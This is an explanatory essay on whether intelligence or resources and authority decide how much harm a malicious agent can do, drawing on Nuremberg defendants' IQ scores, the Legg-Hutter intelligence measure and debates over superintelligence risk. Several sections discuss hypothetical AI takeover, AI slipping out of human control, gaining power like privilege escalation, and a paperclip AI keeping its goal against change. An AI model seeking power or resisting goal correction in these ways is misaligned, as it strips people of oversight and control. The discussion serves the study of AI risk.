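# Does intelligence decide how much harm a malicious agent can do?

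## What is the question, and what argument does it test?

How much harm a person, group or machine can do depends partly on its intelligence and partly on the resources and power it has. A head of state of ordinary intelligence can invade a neighbouring country or cut off food to a province, and millions may die, while a brilliant mathematician with no money, office or followers can injure only the few people within reach. This old contrast now appears in debates about artificial intelligence. Some writers expect a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, and they disagree about how much danger its intelligence alone would create.

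"Intelligence" here means cognitive ability, the skill at reasoning, learning and solving abstract problems that IQ tests measure in people. Power is how much an agent can change the world. It comes from ability, from circumstances, and from resources such as money, weapons, information, computing power, tools and other people's labour. Authority is a further resource, which an agent has when others obey its orders because of office, law, loyalty or fear. A malicious agent is a person, group or AI system that intends harm or accepts it as a consequence of pursuing its goals. A despot is a ruler whose power has few effective checks.

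### The argument

Set out in order, the argument has two claims of fact and two inferences:

1. The despots who killed millions were not exceptionally intelligent.
2. Among people, cognitive ability only weakly predicts whether someone reaches his or her goals.
3. So resources, authority and skills other than abstract reasoning decide much of the harm an agent does.
4. So an AI could be catastrophic without being a strategic genius.

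Parts of this argument appear in many places. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes a version of the first two claims in his May 2026 essay *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He remarks that physicists do not run the world and suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning than with height, though he gives no figures. Patel also points out that if intelligence meant the ability to get what one wants, Stalin would count as the most intelligent person who ever lived. That definition would also make the first premise false by definition, so the argument needs the narrower meaning.

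Testing the argument also requires numbers for "exceptionally" and "weakly". Test designers set the average IQ score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. Scores roughly follow a bell curve, so about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. An IQ of 115 is near the 84th percentile, meaning that about 84% of people score lower, and 130 is near the 98th. In a town of 10,000 people, about 230 would score above 130 and 13 or 14 above 145. An IQ score ranks people against each other. It does not measure a quantity of intelligence the way kilograms measure weight, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70.

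The threshold for "exceptional" intelligence is a choice, and it affects the first premise, since most of the Nazi leaders who took an IQ test at Nuremberg scored well above average. If the threshold is an IQ of 130, a country of 50 million people has more than a million exceptional inhabitants but very few positions from which any of them could start a war.

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two quantities vary together; at 0 they have no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of variance explained, which is the part of the differences in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. If IQ and career success correlated at 0.3, an invented figure, IQ would account for 9 percent of the variance in success (0.3 squared is 0.09) and everything else for 91 percent. People with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above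 the average, would on average be 0.6 standard deviations above the average in success, at about the 73rd percentile, with wide scatter on both sides. Although 9 percent is a small share, a person from the higher-IQ half of the population would have about a 60 percent chance of being in the more successful half.

The other 91 percent includes resources, but also persistence, charm, health, luck and measurement error. A weak link between IQ and success therefore does not show that resources make up the difference, and the third premise needs separate evidence about resources. The premise about despots has a similar gap. A list of only despots cannot show how much intelligence helped them succeed, because it has no comparison group of equally ambitious people who failed. The step to AI assumes that somebody will give the system resources, or that it can get them with no more than ordinary cunning.

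### To reassure and to alarm

Writers who agree on most of these premises have used them for opposite purposes. Some want to reassure readers that a clever AI is not automatically a powerful one. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes the fullest case of this kind ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something about as final). It argues that intelligence helps an agent gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, and an AI may have none of these. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a welcome advantage but far short of power over other people.

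AI Impacts also compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century who can have drinks brought from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge and institutions that other people built over many generations. An AI somewhat cleverer than any single human would likewise depend on society for most of what it could do, and people could refuse it wages, property and a vote.

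Neither point alone is strong evidence. Earnings are a poor measure of the capacity to do harm; a general's salary, for example, doesn't reflect how much the general can destroy. And Alice's handicap may not apply to a machine that can read most of what humanity has written. AI Impacts acknowledges this, guessing that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating with one another. It still considers existential risk a reasonable concern.

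Hanania's *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* offers a different reason for reassurance, based on the problems an agent has to solve. It asks how the AI in a well-known thought experiment, which turns everything into paperclips, including people, would get past the Chinese Communist Party. Hanania argues that intelligence has steeply diminishing returns. Some problems are so easy that extra intelligence is wasted on them, and others are so hard that it hardly helps. A person with an IQ of 120 would probably give a more sensible answer than one with 80 if asked how to bring democracy to China, but Hanania doubts that 160 would improve on 120. Taking over a state looks like one of the hard problems, because the number of relationships grows faster than the number of people. Three guests at a party form 3 pairs, and six guests form 15.

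Hanania says he has low confidence in all this and doesn't claim expertise in AI. One reader replied that nobody can know what a system with an IQ of 1,000 could do, and that it might bypass politics and win by brute force, using a scientific discovery such as an engineered disease. An IQ of 1,000 has no defined meaning, but the objection doesn't depend on the number, because diminishing returns to intelligence in politics wouldn't rule out other routes to power.

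The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* treats intelligence as potential that an agent has to turn into results, often painfully, in an unforgiving world. Its example is Vladimir Putin. Even with dictatorial control over real geopolitical power, he does not get what he wants from other people merely by being intelligent, and overconfidence can leave him worse off. The example supports the case against intelligence being able to overcome any obstacle, but it is also a problem for anyone who thinks authority is decisive instead, since Putin had plenty of that too.

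The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, want to split "intelligence" into capability and power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control over even very capable AI, and they expect directing it to become a growing share of human work.

The alarming use starts from the same separation. If great harm never required genius, it is a mistake to wait for a machine genius before worrying. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point to dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits who played a part in some of the worst catastrophes in history. They fear what people like that could do with advanced technology, including transformative AI. In their account, such people are dangerous because they combine a bad character with a powerful position or tool.

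*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) goes further, describing a scenario with no malicious agent, no sudden leap in AI capabilities and no coordinated bid for power by AI systems. Decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement in labour markets, government and culture, and they gradually give way. This might happen, for example, in states funded by taxes on AI profits. Humanity could permanently lose control of its civilisation and possibly go extinct. This is a forecast about incentives, which the history of despots neither confirms nor refutes, but it rests on the same idea, that control can change hands without anyone being outwitted.

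In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do not accept exceptional performance on a cognitive task as evidence of a complete path to extinction. They also argue that fairly limited systems can become very hard to control once people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

The reassuring writers' claim that intelligence does not bring power is compatible with the alarmed writers' claim that power can do damage without much intelligence. They disagree about how much access AI systems will have. AI Impacts describes a world in which AI systems own nothing and most people distrust them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people let AI systems take over governing because people benefit from doing so.

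### The opposing view

Others reject the separation. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, says, "Compounded over enough time and space, intelligence is an awesome advantage." Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people keep them in zoos. A superintelligence might have a similar advantage over humanity, and then a head start in money or soldiers would count for little. AI Impacts answers that elephants do not rule gnats, and that humans dominate other animals largely because they pool what they learn. This answer has some force against a lone AI with no access to that pool, but much less against one that starts with human knowledge and technology, which is the case the FAQ discusses.

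The FAQ also uses despots as examples, but to support the opposite conclusion. It argues that Hitler took over much of a continent through oratory and a feel for his listeners' prejudices, and that a superintelligence should be more persuasive than any human, so it could do at least as much as he did. The example supports the first premise only if oratory is not part of intelligence. The FAQ treats oratory as another skill that a sufficiently intelligent mind could learn.

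*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, breaks the opposing view into steps:

- AI quickly reaches and then passes the human level.
- A vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones.
- Humans therefore cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest its decisions.
- The imbalance exposes them to manipulation, abuse and catastrophe.

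The study found this chain six times, among four speakers. A related argument, in which a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human welfare) competes with humanity for resources and displaces it, came up 14 times among 12 speakers. These counts measure how often people in the sample argue this way, not whether they are right. The chain depends most on its second step, which infers a difference in power directly from a difference in ability.

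### What "decisive" can mean

Much of the quarrel comes from the word "decisive", which covers three separate claims about intelligence.

One claim is that great harm requires exceptional intelligence. The premise about despots bears on this claim, and a single well-documented ruler of ordinary ability who killed millions would refute it. The conclusion about AI denies the same claim for machines, and the alarming use of the argument depends on that denial. Even if the claim is false, great harm may still require some lower level of intelligence. A despot has to hold a coalition together and see plots coming, and one who can do neither will not stay in office long enough to do much damage.

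Another claim is that intelligence is sufficient, so that an agent with enough of it will gain great power whatever it starts with. The reassuring use depends on this being false. Within the human range, the weak link between ability and success is evidence against it, since a great many people score above 130 on IQ tests and have no power over others. The FAQ cites one exception, Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who turned a design posted to an internet forum into a fortune of billions. But the claim concerns minds far above the human range, and none of the four premises includes observations of such minds. Someone can therefore accept all four and still believe that a superintelligence would gain great power from almost any starting position.

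The remaining claim is that intelligence explains most of the difference in harm between one agent and another. This is a claim about variance, so the weak correlation among people and the premise about resources both bear on it directly. Whether it is true depends on which agents are compared. Suppose that power were simply the sum of ability and resources, that the two were uncorrelated, and that the standard deviation of resources were three times that of ability. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so ability would explain 10 percent of the variance in power, a correlation of about 0.32. Now suppose that new kinds of mind join the population and make the standard deviation of ability nine times as large, while the spread of resources and the power added by each unit of ability stay the same. Ability would then explain 81 parts in 90, or 90 percent, of the variance. Real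 power is surely not a simple sum, but the example shows how a factor can matter little in comparisons among humans and a great deal once superintelligences are included.

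## Is intelligence the same as the ability to achieve goals?

Patel's essay *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* grew out of a conversation in which someone asked him what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel admitted that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which is why he made his remark about Stalin. He grants that such men are competent and clever, but people who imagine a superintelligence do not picture a stronger version of Trump.

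Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people about where power comes from, because their designers built them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, he thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. About current AI systems, he claims only that developers train them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at those tasks has no strong connection with power.

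He also distinguishes individuals from groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, Patel says that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with outcomes among nations. The national comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because richer countries also give their children more schooling, which raises test scores. Patel concludes that automated firms will probably outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, without any single AI needing to outthink everyone. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, as he writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

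One reader replied by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can be important for gaining power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because charisma, ambition and a taste for risk matter too. The objection is fair. Few physicists have tried to run a country, so their lack of power shows little about what intelligence can do in politics.

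A longer reply uses Patel's point about groups to argue against him. Humans have to combine different people's abilities, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct those people. An AI could have both a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, and thousands of nearly identical copies of it could pursue the same goals. Such a system would have some of the advantages of a society. It would still have to obtain enough computing power to run the copies.

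### Legg and Hutter's measure

Patel's first answer closely resembles a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. After comparing many definitions by psychologists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

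Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive. The reward is a number that tells the agent how well it is doing, so the environment sets the goal.
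- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaged over chance. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
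- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

In one of Legg and Hutter's example environments, an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a number of rounds and changes its guess.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with a complexity of 3 bits and a complicated one with a complexity of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A generalist with an expected reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one would score about 0.113. A specialist with expected rewards of 0 and 1 would score about 0.001. For this reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played superb chess but could do nothing else.

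Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Even as a purely theoretical definition, it helps with the case of Stalin, because it counts expected reward over many environments, and one career is a single run through one of them. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note. By the 13th note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots, as planned from the start. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live, even though yes was the more intelligent choice.

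Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent the same goals, so a lack of interest in a goal doesn't lower an agent's score. This also answers an objection from one of Patel's readers, that if intelligence means achieving your own goals, the physicist Edward Witten would count as less intelligent for never having written a great novel, even if he never wanted to write one.

### The same decision-maker with and without an army

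Suppose Vera and Otto each want to capture a port city, and the reward is 1 for taking it and 0 for failing. The expected reward is then simply the probability of success. These invented numbers describe their chances:

| | Without an army | With an army |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | 5% | 90% |
| Otto | 1% | 70% |

An army raises Otto's chance of success seventyfold, although he reasons exactly as he did before. If Otto has an army and Vera has none, he is 14 times as likely to succeed as she is. Anyone who judged intelligence by results alone would call him much more intelligent than her, when his advantage comes from the army. When both have an army or neither does, Vera is more likely to succeed. If the two situations count equally, her chance of success averages 47.5% and Otto's averages 35.5%.

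Legg and Hutter's measure holds resources fixed if the army counts as part of the environment. Suppose Vera and Otto can both give the order to attack the harbour. In one environment ten thousand soldiers obey, and in the other nobody does. The measure scores both of them in both environments with the same weights, so commanding the army in real life gives neither an advantage. Intelligence in this broad sense is how well an agent achieves its goals across many situations, given the same starting resources.

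The word "starting" matters because people can use their ability to acquire resources. If Otto began with nothing and recruited his soldiers himself, taking the army away before comparing him with Vera would hide some of his skill. Stalin did not inherit the Soviet state, so his rise within it is some evidence of his ability to achieve goals, though luck also played a part. The orders he could give once he controlled the state are much weaker evidence, because he then had a government to carry them out.

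*intelligence as privilege escalation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes intelligence from "keyholder" power, which is power that existing systems already grant someone. For example, a billionaire can move money because a bank accepts his password and signature. The essay describes intelligence as the ability to gain privileges that nobody meant to give you, as a hacker does. According to the essay, a superintelligence could gain a very large amount of power this way, but probably no individual human has ever made such a drastic and rapid jump. The essay also argues that existing power is usually the best source of more power, because assets make it easier to acquire further assets.

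Ability is harder to separate from resources for an AI than for Otto, because computing power is a resource and a system that can use more of it may also make better decisions. Legg and Hutter reject including limits on computation in their definition of intelligence. They argue that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving abilities would not count as more intelligent than a person merely because its brain is smaller. On their measure, an AI that decides better because it runs on more chips is more intelligent. A researcher would have to compare systems with the same amount of computing power to find out whether an AI's success comes from its ability or its hardware. Legg and Hutter also quote a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, which limits intelligence to the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals and so excludes the army but still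 includes the chips.

### Are charm and cunning part of intelligence?

Patel contrasts the skills of politicians with the manipulation of abstract concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued since at least 2007 that such contrasts rest on too narrow an idea of intelligence, one based on chess masters and professors, because charm, persuasion and cunning also come from the brain. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument. It agrees that nerds don't run the world, but explains that the book uses "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, rather than nerds from jocks. That includes the engineering that put people on the moon, oratory that moves a crowd to tears and even a soldier's skill in aiming a rifle.

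Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to people who ask where an AI would get money or guns. The first humans had neither, and human minds invented both without anyone else's economy to help.

The argument works against anyone who assumes that an AI can be good only at mathematics and code, because if a brain can learn to charm people, it is hard to see why a machine could not. But the fact that the brain produces charm doesn't show that people who are good at abstract reasoning are also charming, and the premise about human success is about that link. It also doesn't show that charm is part of intelligence, since the brain also produces fear, loyalty and the urge to sleep, which few people would call intelligence.

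Much of a person's influence comes from things other than their mind. Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, mentions good looks and an attractive voice, and adds that a brilliant person without arms or legs would not escape a lion. In his view, humans came to dominate other animals through a set of tools that includes hands, vocal cords, upright walking and a brain able to absorb culture. Obedience also depends on the people who receive an order. A general follows a president's instruction because the general recognises the office, however the president came to hold it.

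Vinding also compares the mathematician John von Neumann with Putin and Trump. Von Neumann was a genius, but he reportedly favoured bombing the enemy immediately, and Vinding thinks he would have been a poor choice to lead a bid for world domination. One quotation is weak evidence of how von Neumann would have governed, but the comparison does show that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning until somebody names the task.

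The premise about despots also depends on what "intelligence" means. A ruler with an average IQ and an exceptional talent for intrigue supports the premise only if that talent, like Hitler's oratory, doesn't count as intelligence.

### General and instrumental intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon found a related ambiguity in the standard argument that AI endangers humanity. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) sets out the argument as they understand it. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

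Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, a collection of cognitive abilities that matches or exceeds the human level in every relevant respect. The claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason about how to achieve whatever goal one has. They argue that an AI with superhuman general intelligence would also be superhumanly good at ethics, so it would realise that it should not turn everyone into paperclips and would change its goal. They tried using each meaning throughout the argument and tentatively concluded that neither repaired it.

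Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, answers that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. Suppose an AI built to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It has to compare the two goals by some standard, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the old one. It would switch if a stronger AI threatened to smash it for refusing and promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it obeyed, but only because switching would then lead to more paperclips. Häggström finds it hard to name any part of intelligence that does not serve one goal or another, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental.

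Häggström treats ethics the same way. An AI whose only goal is to win at Go could understand the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, but if "utility" means games won, it would reject the statement as false, just as it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He does not consider the matter fully settled, because if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral facts hold whatever an agent's goals are, a very intelligent AI might discover those facts and act on them.

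His answer removes the ambiguity about goals, but the claim about control still needs support. An AI with vastly more instrumental intelligence than humanity would be out of control by definition if such intelligence simply meant getting one's way, but not if it is measured with resources held fixed. Vera is better than Otto in both columns of the table, yet Otto with an army still beats her when she has none. Similarly, an AI that would outperform humanity on equal terms might start with almost nothing while people controlled the power stations, the money and the police. It might still win, depending on how large its advantage was and what people let it use.

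### A single scale

Saying that an AI has "vastly more" intelligence assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but deny that anyone can reduce it to a single number without making arbitrary choices. To get a number, one would have to list every type of task, decide how much each should count, score a system on all of them and combine the scores. One such model might give a system an intelligence level of 3.56, while an equally plausible model with different weights would give a very different number.

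The scores in the two-environment example above depend on the weights. If both environments counted equally, instead of 1/8 and 1/1,024, the generalist and the specialist would each score 0.5. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the programming language used to measure complexity, although they expect this to matter little for highly intelligent machines.

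Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". They expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few people would commit. We therefore can't conclude from strange errors that a system lacks general intelligence, or from a high IQ score that it has the abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. Vinding compares single measures of intelligence to a country's GDP, which is informative although it sums up countless different activities. He suspects that world GDP would be a better guide than IQ to how well a randomly chosen person can achieve a wide range of goals, which would mean that this ability depends mostly on resources.

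These objections do not make superintelligence impossible or meaningless. If one agent did better than another in every environment, it would score higher whatever positive weights anyone chose. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such all-round superiority over humans much less likely than a mixture of great strengths and remaining weaknesses. An agent's particular strengths and weaknesses matter more than its total score when judging how dangerous it is. A system that could design a virus but not fold laundry would be far more worrying than one with the opposite abilities, even if some index gave them equal scores.

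### What can be tested

The second premise, that intelligence only weakly predicts whether people reach their goals, is an empirical claim only if intelligence is meant in the narrow sense of cognitive ability. Researchers can easily test that claim by giving people an IQ test, following their careers and calculating a correlation, which might be high or low. They have no comparable test of goal-achieving ability, because the main evidence for it is success itself. Among people with equal resources and luck, this ability would predict success perfectly, by definition. It might predict success poorly in a population with very unequal resources, but the weak correlation would reflect the inequality.

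Both sides of the debate can go wrong by changing definitions halfway through. A sceptic might show that people with high IQs rarely hold power and conclude that an AI better than any human at everything, including persuasion and intrigue, would be harmless. Someone who fears AI might point to a system's results in mathematics and then treat it as if it had already shown that it could outmanoeuvre governments. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, a September 2026 essay, criticises podcast guests who compare humanity's future with the position of gorillas today before saying what they mean by intelligence. It says they should explain what the machine could accomplish and how those accomplishments would lead to power over people who may resist.

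Clearer definitions would not end the disagreement, because some of it is about facts. Patel wrote in May 2026 that training on tasks like coding is only loosely connected with power. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI do what people intend. He is more pessimistic in Patel's November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano*, where he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with or controlling it. For that to happen, skills learned on technical work would have to carry over to dealing with people, or be strong enough that the system could manage without people.

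## Were history's most destructive rulers unusually intelligent?

The best direct evidence on whether despots were unusually intelligent comes from IQ tests taken in 1945 by 21 leading Nazis held for trial at Nuremberg. They took the Wechsler-Bellevue, which the American psychologist David Wechsler had published in 1939. Its verbal half covers general knowledge, definitions and mental arithmetic, and its "performance" half consists of puzzles, such as copying a pattern with coloured blocks. The Allies had indicted 24 men, but Robert Ley hanged himself in his cell, the industrialist Gustav Krupp was too ill to stand trial, and nobody had caught Martin Bormann.

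Two Americans, the prison psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert, ran the testing. Kelley designed the programme but spoke no German, while Gilbert spoke it fluently but had little clinical experience. They did not get on, and the psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale (2013), in *Anatomy of Malice*, calls their partnership a collaboration from hell. Accounts differ on who gave the IQ test. Scientific American's *The Nazi and the Psychiatrist* credits Kelley with testing Hermann Göring, while others credit Gilbert with giving all the IQ tests. The prosecution never used the results as evidence.

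Famous Trials, a website on legal history, lists all the scores and sentences:

| Defendant | Main position | IQ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht | Central bank president | 143 | Acquitted |
| Arthur Seyss-Inquart | Ruler of the occupied Netherlands | 141 | Death |
| Hermann Göring | Head of the air force | 138 | Death |
| Karl Dönitz | Admiral, Hitler's successor | 138 | 10 years |
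| Franz von Papen | Vice-chancellor | 134 | Acquitted |
| Erich Raeder | Head of the navy | 134 | Life |
| Hans Frank | Ruler of occupied Poland | 130 | Death |
| Hans Fritzsche | Radio propagandist | 130 | Acquitted |
| Baldur von Schirach | Hitler Youth leader | 130 | 20 years |
| Wilhelm Keitel | Chief of the high command | 129 | Death |
| Joachim von Ribbentrop | Foreign minister | 129 | Death |
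| Albert Speer | Armaments minister | 128 | 20 years |
| Alfred Jodl | Chief of operations | 127 | Death |
| Alfred Rosenberg | Minister for the occupied East | 127 | Death |
| Konstantin von Neurath | Foreign minister until 1938 | 125 | 15 years |
| Wilhelm Frick | Interior minister | 124 | Death |
| Walther Funk | Economics minister | 124 | Life |
| Rudolf Hess | Deputy party leader | 120 | Life |
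| Fritz Sauckel | Head of forced labour recruitment | 118 | Death |
| Ernst Kaltenbrunner | Chief of the security police | 113 | Death |
| Julius Streicher | Editor of *Der Stürmer* | 106 | Death |

The 21 men's average IQ score was 128, at about the 97th percentile on the usual scale, and their scores ranged from 106 to 143. The Vintage News (2016) reports that the test's label for scores of 128 and above was "very superior", a band that held about 2.2 percent of the population. Twelve of the men were in that band, while a random group of 21 people would usually contain one such person or none.

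*Understanding Madmen* (Coolidge, Davis and Segal, 2007) puts 17 of the 21 Nuremberg defendants at or above the 95th percentile, which falls at an IQ of 124.7. Fifteen of them scored 125 or more, and the count reaches 17 only if it includes Frick and Funk, who scored 124. History Room (2021) lists Neurath at 123 instead of 125, which would reduce the counts to 14 and 16. The exact count hardly matters, because chance alone would put only about one man in 21 at that level.

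### How far to trust the scores

Some of the conditions probably raised the scores. The men had been spending long hours alone in their cells and enjoyed the tests. *Bats and Dancing Bears* (Najafi and Zillmer), an interview with a neuropsychologist who co-wrote a book on the Nuremberg records, describes prisoners asking to retry items they got wrong, which would inflate a score if the tester counted the retries. It also describes them competing to outdo each other. Göring was delighted with his 138 until he learned that Schacht and Seyss-Inquart had beaten him, then declared the test unreliable. Other conditions could have lowered the scores. The men were demoralised and on trial for their lives, and one of them, Hess, claimed to have lost his memory.

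Translation could have raised or lowered the scores. Wechsler wrote the test in English for Americans, and a word or a general-knowledge question can become easier or harder in German. The norms used to convert raw points into an IQ also came from Americans, whom Wechsler had tested in the 1930s. In many countries average performance on IQ tests rose by roughly three points a decade during the twentieth century, so people who take a test several years after the norming score slightly too high. In 1945 this would have added two or three points at most.

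Age adjustment matters more for particular men. An IQ score compares a person with others of about the same age, and older people solve fewer of the puzzles. *Age Effects on Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-III Subtests*, a study of a later version of the test, notes that the decline in the Wechsler-Bellevue norming data was steeper on the performance half than on the verbal half. Schacht was 68 and Neurath 72, so a younger man with the same IQ would have answered more items. The adjusted score is still more useful for the premise about despots, because it is a better guide to how able these men had been in their prime.

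None of this is large enough to bring the group's mean score down to the population average. Lowering every score by ten points would still leave a mean of 118, near the 88th percentile, although only Schacht and Seyss-Inquart would remain above 130.

A more serious difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. Those tested were ministers, admirals and senior officials, three of them with doctorates, and nobody gave the same test to the cabinet of a peaceful country. Their scores may be typical of people who reach high office anywhere and unrelated to committing atrocities. Coolidge and colleagues report that when researchers compared the Nuremberg elite with over 200 lower-ranking Nazis and Danish collaborators, the groups differed mainly in education, occupation and social class, and little in psychological disorder. However, that comparison used inkblot tests and gives no IQ scores for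 the lower ranks.

Seven of the defendants (Schacht, Papen, Neurath, Raeder, Dönitz, Keitel and Jodl) had made careers in banking, politics, diplomacy or the armed forces before Hitler took power, so older German institutions had selected them. Their average IQ was 133. The eight defendants who had joined the Nazi Party before 1930 (Göring, Hess, Rosenberg, Frank, Frick, Streicher, Sauckel and Schirach) averaged 124. Eight men are too few to support a firm conclusion, and their scores range from 106 to 138. But their paths to power were the most like Hitler's of anyone in the table, and their average was somewhat lower than that of the defendants as a whole.

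Judging by the verdicts, the Nuremberg defendants with higher IQ scores did not commit worse crimes. The three acquitted men averaged 136, the seven sentenced to prison 128 and the eleven condemned to death 126. A verdict is a crude measure of harm, and a clever defendant may be better at defending himself. Still, Schacht, who had the highest score, spent ten months of 1944 in a concentration camp under suspicion of plotting against Hitler, while Sauckel, with 118, ran a programme that deported five million people for forced labour. Kaltenbrunner, with the second-lowest score, headed the organisation that included the Gestapo.

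The table omits the most important men. Göring complained during the trial that the four real conspirators, Hitler, Himmler, Bormann and Goebbels, were absent. He had an obvious motive for blaming them, but it is true that the table has no scores for any of the four. The defendants' scores don't show how intelligent Hitler was, because a despot may choose senior subordinates who are cleverer than himself or too dull to threaten him.

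### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Nobody ever gave Hitler, Stalin or Mao an IQ test, so we have only the testimony of people who knew them and the judgement of historians. The assessments of Nazi prisoners at Nuremberg give some idea of how reliable such impressions are. According to Jewish Review of Books' *Psychology at Nuremberg*, the psychologist Gilbert gave Göring the Rorschach inkblot test and concluded that he was of average intelligence. The psychiatrist Kelley thought Göring's responses revealed intelligence. Göring had an IQ of 138, and both men had spent a good deal of time with him. Kelley also had prisoners make up stories about pictures, and Scientific American's *Listening to Stories from Nazis* recounts that he found Rosenberg, who had an IQ of 127, intellectually lazy.

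Hitler did poorly at school and left at 16 without finishing, and the Vienna Academy of Fine Arts rejected him twice. Yet his generals and Albert Speer remembered his extraordinary memory for technical details, such as the calibres and ranges of guns, which he used to embarrass less prepared experts. He read a great deal, and wrote in *Mein Kampf* that a good reader picks out whatever fits the picture he already has. This is a poor way to learn, because it protects mistaken beliefs from correction.

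Hitler was a lazy administrator. Ian Kershaw's biography describes a ruler who got up late, disliked paperwork and left subordinates to guess what he wanted. The German cabinet met for the last time in February 1938. His political skill is much harder to deny. In August 1932 President Hindenburg offered him only the vice-chancellorship. Hitler refused, although his party was short of money and many members wanted a share of power at once, and less than six months later he was chancellor. Refusing was a gamble, but it also required him to judge fairly accurately how badly the conservatives around Hindenburg needed him.

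Two of Hitler's later decisions did the most to destroy him. In June 1941 he invaded the Soviet Union, expecting to win within months, and most of his troops had no winter clothing when the cold came. On 11 December, with that campaign stalling outside Moscow, he declared war on the United States. His treaty with Japan did not require this, because Japan was the one that had attacked, at Pearl Harbor.

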